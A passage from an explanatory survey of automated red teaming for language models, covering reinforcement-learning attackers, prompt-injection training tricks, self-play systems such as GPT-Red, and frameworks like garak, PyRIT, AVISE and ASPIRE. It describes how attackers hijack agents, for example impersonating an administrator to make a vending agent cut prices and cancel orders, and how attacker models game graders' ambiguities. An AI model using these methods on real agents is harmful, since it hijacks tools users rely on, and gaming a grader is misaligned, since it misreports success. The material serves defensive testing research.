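- KL is the same penalty that Perez and colleagues used, and it keeps the attacker's text readable.
- π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x. Subtracting its logarithm gives a bonus for unlikely outputs, called an entropy bonus.
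- Each Bᵢ is a novelty reward, which falls as x becomes more similar to anything the attacker wrote earlier in training. One compares wording and another compares meaning.
- β, λ and the wᵢ set the weights.

Suppose one question scores 0.9 for toxicity but loses 0.5 for resembling earlier questions, while another scores 0.6 and loses only 0.1. The totals are 0.4 and 0.5, so training favours the second question.

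The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters. Against two instruction-following models, it found more toxic replies than earlier methods did, and its questions were more varied. Simpler remedies were less effective. A larger KL penalty gave more variety but fewer successful attacks, and the entropy bonus alone barely helped, because an attacker can be random without asking new kinds of questions.

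Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2-7B, which had given no toxic replies in Meta's own test. This result depends heavily on the classifier. In one published example, the classifier rated a reply 94% likely to be toxic when the chatbot had politely explained that a language model can't become a doctor. In another, the chatbot denies that college football is a real activity. These are bad answers, but few people would call them toxic, so the attacker may partly have learned to find the classifier's mistakes.

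The novelty weights also need tuning, or training can favor novelty over successful attacks. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past outputs encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separates choosing goals from training the attacker. The system first generates a varied set of instructions, each with its own criteria for success. Each instruction tells the attacker what to attempt, and its criteria become the reward. The attacker can't use one weakness for every goal, because each goal has a different test. In the multi-step part, the attacker makes several attempts in sequence and gets a higher reward for attempts that differ from its earlier ones.

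### RL-Hammer and PISmith: learning from rare successes

Attackers are harder to train for prompt injection, because a well-defended target blocks nearly everything an untrained attacker writes. RL-Hammer, published in 2025, trains the attacker against an undefended model and a defended one together, so that at least some attempts succeed.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports two separate problems when successes are rare. The attacker copies the few attacks that work, so its outputs become alike and it stops exploring. Even if it keeps exploring, the many failures outweigh the few successes in each update, although a success reveals an actual weakness and a failure shows only that one wording didn't work.

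PISmith has a remedy for each problem. It adds an entropy bonus when the attacker's outputs become too uniform, and makes the bonus larger when successes are scarce. It also multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by

1 + (m − 1)·(τ − r̄)/τ,

where r̄ is the average reward, τ is a threshold and m is the largest multiplier, for example 5. If the average reward is half the threshold, the multiplier is 3, so an advantage of 3 becomes 9. Once the average reaches the threshold, the multiplier is 1 and training proceeds as usual.

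Yin and colleagues tested these remedies on a small version of Meta SecAlign. They trained a four-billion-parameter attacker on 100 question-answering examples and tried it on 13 sets of tasks. These are the average success rates for a single attempt:

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| TAP | 11% |
| PAIR | 16% |
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
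| PISmith without the multiplier | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

Exploration mattered most, because the multiplier can only amplify successes the attacker has already found. PISmith's lead over RL-Hammer was much smaller on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests one decision at a time, where PISmith succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-5-nano and RL-Hammer succeeded 86% of the time.

PISmith's results also depended on its training tasks. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, it succeeded in 24% of single attempts after training on the office tasks alone, and in 52% after training on tasks from AgentDyn as well. The lower success rate was therefore partly due to narrow training rather than the target's robustness.

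### When every attack fails

By September 2026, PISmith had no successes to learn from on some newer models. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, but its success rate on AgentDyn stayed at 0%, as did RL-Hammer's.

The paper expresses the problem as a probability. If each attack on a task succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, a group of K attacks contains both successes and failures with probability

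1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

The attacker learns only from such mixed groups. With groups of ten, about 65% are mixed when s = 10%, but only one in a thousand is mixed when s = 0.01%.

The team solved this with a curriculum, training the attacker on the same tasks against increasingly resistant targets. Before each stage, they checked that the attacker already succeeded occasionally against the next target. Starting with an easy model was not enough. An attacker that started on GPT-4o-mini reached a success rate of only 1.4% against Luna within ten attempts per scenario, while one that started on GPT-5-nano reached 87.5%. For Terra, leaving out the intermediate stage on Luna reduced the rate from 45.0% to 1.6%.

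The final attacker succeeded against Luna in 93.8% of scenarios within ten attempts and in 69.6% of single attempts. Against Terra, the rates were 45.0% and 18.3%. These averages include the GitHub tasks the attacker trained on. Its ten-attempt rate against Terra was 58.3% on the GitHub tasks, and 45.0% and 31.7% on the other two groups of tasks.

The attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. Its success rate within ten attempts ranged from 21.8% on Gemini-3.6-flash to 95.4% on a DeepSeek model. Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same attacker then reached 73.9% on version 1.3, although Meta had reported that this version resists injections better.

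Two trained attackers scored zero on models that a better-prepared one could break. A tester should therefore check that an attacker's success rate rose during training before treating its final failures as evidence of security.

### Do successful attacks make good training data?

Developers also use the attacks to train their models. Security teams call this combination of attack and defence purple teaming. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a more successful attacker doesn't always supply better training data.

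He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 AgentDyn cases and used the successful attacks to train two small models. They trained each model either by reinforcement learning or by supervised training, in which the model imitates safe responses. They then attacked the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three methods not used in training, and recorded the highest of the three success rates. The table includes results for their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

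| Source of training attacks | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | Qwen3-4B, supervised | Llama-8B, reinforcement | Llama-8B, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE-Red | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith broke 69% of the training cases on Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer broke 33%, yet the defender trained on PISmith's attacks was weaker in three of the four comparisons. With 40 cases, each case is worth 2.5 percentage points, so three of the gaps between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two cases. The claim that PISmith's data is worse therefore depends mainly on the first column. PIPETTE-Red's advantage is more consistent.

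He and colleagues attribute the difference to mode collapse that ordinary measures of variety miss. RL-Hammer has optional rewards for varied text, but its developers found that the attacker could earn them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences while reusing the same idea. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of one attack may learn to resist only that strategy.

PIPETTE-Red rewards new strategies instead of new wording:

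1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A program condenses these descriptions into a "dictionary" of basic strategies, which it can combine to describe more complicated attacks.
3. For each new attack, a grader rates from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary explains it. The program rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1, giving an explainability score E.
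4. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − E, and a failed attack earns no bonus.
5. The program regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier trick.

An attack that the dictionary fully explains has E = 1 and earns no bonus, however original its wording. An attack rated 2 has E = 0.25 and earns a bonus of 0.75.

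The researchers measured coverage by how well each attacker's strategies explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, PISmith's stagnated, and PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. PIPETTE-Red has an advantage because it trains on this kind of score. But it also broke more of the training cases than the other two, so seeking variety did not make it less successful.

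The complete PIPETTE system also changes the defender's training to teach it to ignore an injection without abandoning the user's task. On Qwen3.6-27B, an evolutionary search succeeded in 70% of the 40 cases before this training and 5% afterwards. In the same test, it succeeded in 30% of cases against SecOPD, another trained defence. The search used an attacker model with only four billion parameters, and PIPETTE's 5% might rise against a stronger attacker. On AgentDyn, a different benchmark, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke SecOPD in 87.1% of scenarios within ten attempts, without having trained against it.

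### Self-play: the target learns too

An attacker stops earning reward for repeating an attack if the target learns to resist it. In self-play, the attacker and defender train at the same time, so the defender learns from each successful attack.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used one model for both roles. Their system, Self-RedTeam, gives the model a harmful or harmless request to rewrite as an attacker. The model then answers the rewritten request as a defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A classifier judges the request and the answer, and the rewards work as follows:

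- If the answer is harmful, the attacker gains and the defender loses. If it is safe, the reverse happens.
- The defender also gains by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so refusing everything doesn't pay. The attacker gains if the defender gets either wrong.
- The attacker earns an extra reward for preserving the intent of the original request.
- Both roles earn a small reward for keeping private reasoning separate from the public answer.

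The paper includes a theoretical guarantee that every answer is safe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve its result by changing strategy alone. The guarantee assumes that refusing always earns the defender at least zero and that an unsafe answer earns less than zero. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender would do better by refusing, so the players would not be at equilibrium. But real training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" here means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe.

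Self-play produced more varied attacks. The researchers sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The defenders improved as well. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of an attack over several turns of conversation fell only from 76% to 66%, perhaps because the training game consisted of single messages.

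### GPT-Red

OpenAI scaled up self-play in GPT-Red, the attacker behind the converted agent tasks described earlier. Its defenders are separate models, not the attacker in another role. Wallace and colleagues describe the training loop:

1. The program chooses a task and one of several defenders. It also picks a place to insert the attack and a goal, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. It can also write code to try many versions at once.
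3. It submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks determine whether the attack obeys the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing, however well it works.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. The program calculates a reward for each side and updates both models.

The trial runs in step 2 helped even an untrained attacker. In one experiment, revising a single attack after each reply worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially with many queries. PAIR's attacker models gained little from long conversations in 2023, so newer models seem to make better use of feedback.

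#### Separate rewards and validity checks

For an indirect injection, GPT-Red earns its reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns its reward only if it resists the attack and completes the original task. If an agent comparing suppliers notices a planted instruction and stops working, neither side is rewarded. The defender therefore has an incentive to remain useful, and the attacker can't earn a reward merely by causing confusion.

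In a direct injection, the attacker tries to make the target break a rule set by its developer. A program can often check whether the target broke the rule, and one side's gain is usually the other's loss. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

Jailbreaks need extra validity checks. The system rejects a request that already contains the harmful information and asks only for a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing materially new. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

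Attackers still found flaws in the tests. In one direct-injection task, the rules banned Unicode symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities, which inflates the success rate without exposing much weakness in the target.

#### Why it needed many defenders

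In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn were also narrow, doing well against that defender and worse against others.

A varied group of defenders makes it harder for an attacker to rely on one trick, especially if each defender resists different attacks. GPT-Red has to probe each defender for its particular weakness. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted to each.

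Self-play also kept the attacker improving. Its success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, including early ones, so the attacker did not just replace old skills with new ones.

The finished GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. OpenAI let it practice on a simulation of an AI agent that ran an office vending machine, then use its attack on the real agent. It impersonated an administrator to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

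### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker precursors on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's web post of July 2026. The published results for GPT-5.6 range widely with the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in a replica of the contest with 41 agent scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
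| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | The model resists between 50% and 89% |
| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | The model resists all of them, after correction of one grading error |

The third row reports the most demanding test. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld one dataset from each type of task, as well as all the agentic coding tasks. On the hardest of these sets, up to half of the attacks still succeeded, which the 0.05% figure does not reflect.

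GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. According to the web post, the model's general abilities were unaffected and it did not start refusing legitimate requests.

A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence for GPT-Red's method than comparing successive models, because much besides GPT-Red changed between those models. OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct injections.

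### How far the results can be trusted

Few organisations could repeat the work, because OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning stage of its recent flagship models. OpenAI has kept GPT-Red private so that real attackers can't use it. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether GPT-Red misses some kinds of attack.

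GPT-Red also supplied many of the tests. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks that the paper uses to compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 consist of attacks from OpenAI's own trained attackers. Results on the strongest attacks, which were withheld from training, show that the model did more than memorise its training examples, but these attacks may share strategies with those used in training. The human attacks are more independent, but they are fixed, and contestants developed them against older models.

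The main risk, which PIPETTE's experiments illustrate, is that training against a narrow range of attacks produces narrow defences. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mostly by reading them, and did not publish a measure of how many strategies the attacks cover. They acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks.

*Climbing the Hill* provides an outside check on the same family of models. An attacker built on a four-billion-parameter open model hijacked GPT-5.6-Terra in 45.0% of AgentDyn scenarios within ten attempts. This doesn't contradict the 0.05% figure, which is for direct injections against a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while AgentDyn tests indirect injections. OpenAI also ran its tests at roughly high reasoning effort, while *Climbing the Hill* used medium. But resistance to a very strong attacker in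 one set of tests did not make the whole family resistant to a much smaller attacker with different training. The same attacker also hijacked a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in 47.3% of scenarios within ten attempts, although it had never trained against that model.

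## How complete testing frameworks are organised

An attacker such as GPT-Red is one part of a testing system. Testers also have to connect it to the product, run the attacks, grade the results, keep records and tell the developers what to repair. A testing framework is software that does this work, so a team can change the attack or the target without rebuilding everything else. Some recent frameworks also choose what to test.

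### The parts that recur

Frameworks use different names for much the same parts:

- The connection to the target sends inputs to a model or product and collects its outputs. For the email assistant described earlier, it would also fill the test inbox and read the outbox.
- The test source supplies stored prompts, templates or attack goals.
- An attacker model, which is optional, writes new inputs or revises stored ones.
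- The runner starts each test, repeats it if necessary and passes information between the other parts.
- The grader decides whether the attack succeeded.
- The store keeps the inputs, outputs, verdicts and settings.
- The report sorts the failures so that people can act on them.

In a static test, information flows in one direction, from the test source to the report. In an adaptive test, the grader's verdict also goes back to the attacker model. One framework can run both types. A tester can also run the same attacks on a bare model and on the finished product with its filters by changing only the connection to the target.

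### garak

In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source scanner developed mainly at the chipmaker Nvidia. They modelled it on Nmap, a program that sends messages to the computers on a network and analyses the replies. Each of garak's "probes" tests for one kind of weakness, such as repeating training data or recommending software packages that don't exist, and a run can send thousands of prompts. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them. "Detectors" then check the replies. Some search for telltale phrases or look up package names in a public index to find invented ones. These detectors find only the known problem they were written for, so others are classifiers trained to recognise, for example, toxic replies.

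Most of garak's probes send their prompts in a fixed order. One exception uses a version of GPT-2 as an attacker, trained on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into a bad reply. Across seven targets, the share of toxic replies ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an older open model. Many developers had already used those public conversations to make their models safer, so garak also saves every successful prompt in a "hitlog", which users can use to retrain the attacker.

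Derczynski and colleagues reject the use of garak as a benchmark. Users choose their own probes, so two runs may not measure the same thing, and a toxic reply is a security failure only if it breaks a policy that someone has set for the target. They want garak to help people find weaknesses and write such a policy. They also warn that detectors may need checking against human labels for each new model. Garak is still in use. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial published by the software company Red Hat in September, recommends it to teams that want a first scan of an in-house chatbot.

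### PyRIT

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source framework, because there were too many possible attacks to cover by hand, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Automation also let the team repeat attacks often enough to estimate how likely a failure was. The team's testing had been fully manual, and people still direct it with automated support.

According to Microsoft's *Architecture* page, a PyRIT tester can combine almost any set of prompts with any attack method, converter, target and scorer, or leave a part out. Converters change a prompt's form, for instance from text to audio, and testers can stack several of them. Scorers do the grading and can call a language model. Microsoft's *user guide* lists TAP among the ready-made attacks. It also lists a database for conversations and scores, standard test scenarios and a graphical interface.

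This flexibility suits specialists who want to build their own tests. A team without that expertise will find garak easier, because it comes with many probes that already have matching detectors.

### AVISE and its 25-case test

In April 2026 researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland published a third open-source framework, *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026). They criticise garak for relying heavily on static attacks and PyRIT for lacking formal reports. They designed AVISE to test other kinds of AI system as well as language models. Each kind of target has its own pipeline with four phases (prepare, run, evaluate and report), and researchers add a test by implementing those phases.

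| Part | garak | PyRIT | AVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the target | Generator | Target | Connector |
| Test source | Probes, altered by buffs | Datasets, altered by converters | Security Evaluation Tests |
| Attacker model | In one type of probe | In some attacks, such as TAP | Optional in the published test |
| Runner | Harness | Attack | Execution engine |
| Grader | Detectors | Scorers | Evaluators |
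| Store | Full log and hitlog | Database | Logs inside the report |
| Report | Web page grouped by type of weakness | Stored results and a graphical interface | Logs, statistics and a summary written by a model |

Lempinen and his co-authors demonstrated AVISE with 25 conversations based on a published jailbreak, Red Queen. In each, the user claims to be worried about someone else's crime and gradually asks for details of how to commit it. The messages come from templates, so they may not fit if the target replies unexpectedly. An optional attacker model therefore adapts every message after the first to the target's latest reply. The attacker is a small model with three billion parameters, which also grades the final answer when given different instructions.

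With the attacker model, the grader recorded failures in all nine open models tested, at rates from 8% for Qwen 3.5 to 84% for Ministral 3. The researchers then read all 450 conversations, half of them run with the attacker model and half without:

| | With attacker model | Without attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers according to people | 108 of 225 (48%) | 19 of 225 (8%) |
| Harmful answers according to the grader | 113 of 225 (50%) | 60 of 225 (27%) |
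| Grader's accuracy | 92% | 79% |
| Share of its flags that were correct | 89% | 27% |

The grader's 92% accuracy therefore applies only to tests that use the attacker model. Without it, harmful answers were so rare that a grader that never flagged anything would also have been right 92% of the time. The grader also wrongly flagged 21% of harmless answers in these tests, compared with 10% when the attacker model was used. Lempinen and colleagues had written the grader's instructions for conversations that stayed on course, and many conversations without the attacker model did not. The attacker model nearly doubled the success rate according to the grader, but increased it almost sixfold according to the human labels.

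Changing one part of a framework can make another part less reliable, even though the software lets users swap parts freely. The test also has too few conversations to rank similar models. Qwen 3.5 had two failures in 25 conversations, which is compatible with a true failure rate between 2% and 25%. AVISE's report recommends at least 100 runs.

### ASPIRE: a framework that plans its own tests

With these three frameworks, a person chooses which weaknesses to look for. AutoDojo writes its own injections but takes its user tasks and attack goals from existing benchmarks. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), published by Google in October, automates the choice of goal as well. It is meant to help developers find where their own agent is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. It has access to the agent's tool descriptions and a record of every step the agent takes, access that an outside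 attacker would usually lack.

#### Reconnaissance and the behaviour graph

ASPIRE first studies the agent without attacking it. It lists the places where an outsider's text could appear, such as a mailbox or calendar, and the "access tools" that read from them. It also lists the "action tools" that can change something, such as a tool that sends email. From these lists it derives possible harms and ways outside text might influence the agent.

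It then draws a behaviour graph, a map of the routes by which outside text could lead to harm. A typical route is

place → access tool → what the agent reads → planning → action tool → changed state.

Each link in the graph has a status based on the tests so far, such as untested, supported or blocked. In the paper's example, an attacker planted text in a calendar. The agent read the text in all four tests and then sent an email in two of them. A confirmation step blocked another route, and nobody had yet tested whether the text could reach the agent's long-term memory. The graph records only what the tests have shown about the agent's behaviour, not how the underlying model works internally.

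#### From test plan to verdict

ASPIRE first writes a test plan

z = (C, M, E),

where C is the harmful consequence, M is the method of influence and E is the place where the outside text appears. It then turns the plan into a test that it can run,

x = (C, M, E, T, P),

by adding an ordinary user request T and the injected text P. For a calendar test, T might ask the agent to review the week's appointments. The models that plan the tests don't have to write P, so they can concentrate on which parts of the agent still need testing instead of endlessly rewording one attack.

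A run has eight rounds, each with six steps:

1. The program summarises the graph, including the routes that have worked and the points where other attempts stopped.
2. Two language models, called experts, each propose up to eight plans. The Explore expert looks for new harms and little-tested routes. The Exploit expert follows up near misses, repeats confirmed weaknesses and checks whether they also occur elsewhere.
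3. Another model writes the user request and the injected text for each plan.
4. The program runs the agent in a test environment.
5. Fixed rules check whether the harm occurred, for example whether the agent called the relevant tool and the expected change followed. A language model helps to interpret complicated records and works out where a failed attempt stopped.
6. The program updates the graph.

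ASPIRE confirms a weakness only if the fixed rules are satisfied and the record connects the injected text to the harm, so the language model can't confirm one by itself. These requirements guard against the kind of grading error found in AVISE's test and against counting harm that the agent would have done anyway.

At the end, developers get a report that traces each confirmed weakness from the outside text through the tool calls to the harm. They also get a map showing which combinations of harm, method and place succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or remain untested. He et al. do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security.

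#### What ASPIRE found

The main experiments used the workplaces from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but not their user tasks or attack goals. The target was Gemini-3.7-Flash, run either as an agent that plans and acts in a single loop or as one with a separate planner. The table shows the share of tests that succeeded for each model that ran ASPIRE.

| Model running ASPIRE | AgentDojo, single loop | AgentDojo, separate planner | AgentDyn, single loop | AgentDyn, separate planner |
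|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 52.4% | 54.1% | 37.8% | 44.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 26.5% | 24.7% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.9% | 15.9% | 24.8% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.9% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 28.3% |

The success rate of about 50% that the paper highlights applies to AgentDojo's workplaces with the best attacker. Three other methods, including a general-purpose attacker agent without a behaviour graph, succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests on the same target. One of them, VeriGrey, had reached 67.8% on AgentDojo against the older Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the newer model seems to resist this kind of attack much better.

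ASPIRE could choose the harm and write the user's request, while the other methods had to work with fixed user tasks, so the comparison does not show that ASPIRE writes far better injections. One of its example requests asks the agent to review a schedule and handle any follow-ups, which lets outside text determine the action. In AutoDojo's experiments, attacks on most agents worked much more often when the user's request was vague. Choosing the request is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether any normal use of the agent is dangerous, but the resulting success rate does not measure an outsider's chance of success.

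ASPIRE's success rate also depends on which tests it runs. The Exploit expert returns to weaknesses where attacks have already succeeded, which can raise the rate without revealing anything new. The number of different weaknesses found is more informative. The best attacker found 96 distinct combinations of harm, method and place. It found 81 with only the Explore expert and 24 with only the Exploit expert, even though its success rate was higher with Exploit alone (45.5%) than with Explore alone (40.0%).

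ASPIRE's choice of tests may also explain an odd result with spotlighting, a defence that puts delimiters around outside text. Spotlighting lowered the average success rate across AgentDojo's workplaces from 52.4% to 45.9%, but in the office suite the rate rose from 35.4% to 47.7%. He and colleagues suggest that the delimiters may have made the injected text easier for the agent to follow, or that early refusals may have pushed ASPIRE towards better tests. The rates are hard to compare because the agent faced different tests with and without the defence. To measure a defence, a developer could save the tests from one run and replay them with and without it, then run a new search on the defended agent.

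#### Coverage and cost

ASPIRE found successful attacks involving 60 of the 61 access tools (98.4%) and all 27 places where outside text could appear. Its coverage of action tools, which do the damage, was lower, at 52 of 90 (57.8%). Across both types, it covered 112 of 151 tools (74%). The paper's summary gives tool coverage as 98.4%, which counts only access tools.

Most of the action tools that ASPIRE didn't reach were in AgentDyn, whose tasks need more steps. ASPIRE reached 25 of 27 action tools in AgentDojo's workplaces but 27 of 63 in AgentDyn's, and 7 of 23 in the shopping setting. A tool it didn't reach may be secure, or ASPIRE may not have found the sequence of steps that leads to it.

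The average cost per confirmed weakness ranged from $0.23, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the attacker model on AgentDojo, to $2.00, with Gemini-3.7-Flash on AgentDyn. These figures cover the models' tokens. A company would also have to pay for building the test environment and for engineers to read the reports.

He and colleagues removed parts of ASPIRE to see what each contributed. When a single general model replaced the two experts, the success rate on AgentDojo fell from 52.4% to 34.7%. Without the graph, the success rate fell to zero in all seven workplaces. They conclude that models cannot find these multi-step routes unaided. The drop to zero could also mean that the remaining parts no longer produced workable tests, in which case it would be weaker evidence of the graph's value.

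### What a framework keeps between runs

Unlike PAIR, some frameworks save what they learn from one task to the next, but they differ in what they save.

#### AutoRedTeamer: a library of attacks

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for jailbreak testing that keeps a library of attack programs. One agent searches recent research papers for new methods, writes code for the promising ones and tries them on a few HarmBench requests. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it before adding it to the library. A second agent does the testing, looking up similar past cases and choosing attacks based on their previous success rates and costs, both individually and in combination.

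AutoRedTeamer's library began with four human-devised attacks, and the first agent added eight. On 240 HarmBench requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, or 75% with only the human-devised attacks. PAIR and TAP each succeeded 60% of the time. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer reached 28%, while PAIR and TAP reached at most 5%. AutoDAN-Turbo did better than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o, with 76% against 69%. Newer models have since replaced all these targets, so the framework's design is of more lasting interest than its success rates.

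#### PIMiner: a library of strategies

PIMiner, published in August 2026, saves written strategies for prompt injection instead of programs. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, give it three levels of memory:

- For the current task, it remembers every attempt and what went wrong.
- For the current combination of benchmark and target, it keeps a summary of earlier tasks.
- For future targets, it keeps a library of strategy files.

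Each file describes a general approach, the models and tasks it suits, some examples and the conditions under which it fails. Before each task, a "router" picks the three most relevant files, because loading the whole library would be expensive. After a set of tests, a "digester" adds new strategies and corrects old ones. If a strategy keeps failing on some type of task, the digester narrows that strategy's description.

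Wang and colleagues built the library using four models, then tested it on nine. Within ten attempts per task, PIMiner succeeded on 86.7% of 30 AgentDojo cases against Gemini-2.5-Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 3.3% against Claude Opus 4.5, none of which was used to build the library. Its 40.0% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 is weaker evidence of transfer, because that model was used to build the library. On the scenarios from the 2026 public contest, the library and the summary of earlier tasks together raised the success rate by 18 to 20 percentage points, averaged over four targets.

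#### ASPIRE: lessons about searching

ASPIRE's long-term memory is more abstract. It contains advice on how to conduct a search, such as when to give up on a route that has failed repeatedly. Each entry records the type of decision, whether the experience was good or bad, when the lesson applies, what happened and what to do next time. ASPIRE takes these lessons from points in earlier runs where a decision clearly helped or stalled the search. If the advice conflicts with evidence about the current agent, ASPIRE follows the evidence.

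This memory raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the attacker model and the benchmark. Experiments are comparable only within each paper, so PIMiner's larger gain doesn't prove that its memory is better.

| System | What it keeps | How the next run uses it |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | Attack programs, past cases, success rates and costs | Chooses attacks that worked on similar cases |
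| PIMiner | Strategy files with examples and known limits | Gives the attacker the three most relevant files |
| ASPIRE | Lessons about decisions made during a search | Advises the experts on which plans to prefer |

Any such memory makes results harder to compare over time. If a company tests version 1 of an agent in March and version 2 in June, the framework may have learned more in between. A higher attack success rate in June could then mean that the agent is weaker or that the framework has become better at attacking. Saving a copy of the memory with each set of results would let the company repeat the March test on the June version.

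### Testing before and after release

Once a framework finds weaknesses, someone has to repair them and check the repairs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for the Gemini features in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google learns of new attacks from human red teams, automated red teaming, outside researchers rewarded for their reports, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone. It then goes into a central vulnerability catalogue.

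Google uses a system called Simula to generate variants of each catalogued attack, both to retrain its defences and to test them. Some defences, such as asking the user for confirmation, need only a change of settings, so staff can respond before a model is retrained. Google then simulates attacks on its products with and without the changed defence, to separate its effect from that of other changes to the product.

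Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how well the process works. Google separates its training and validation examples, but variants of one attack could end up in both sets. A defence might then score well only because it recognises that attack. Attacks from a source not used in training would be a harder test.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. A GPU-hour here is one hour on an Nvidia A100 processor or its equivalent, so a single processor would have needed about 80 years. The searches used optimisation, reinforcement learning and methods that adapt during the attack.

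OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from these searches on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly impaired its abilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak allowed an attacker to complete 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate for this attack fell to 0%.

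That 0% shows that the repair worked against one known attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. Its testers had help that a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the policies and immediate feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A large computing budget is therefore poor evidence that a search has found most of the weaknesses.

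Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month before the release, using manual and automated methods. OpenAI plans to keep running its own automated attacks as long as the model is in use. Continued testing matters because safeguards change after release and attackers keep learning.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

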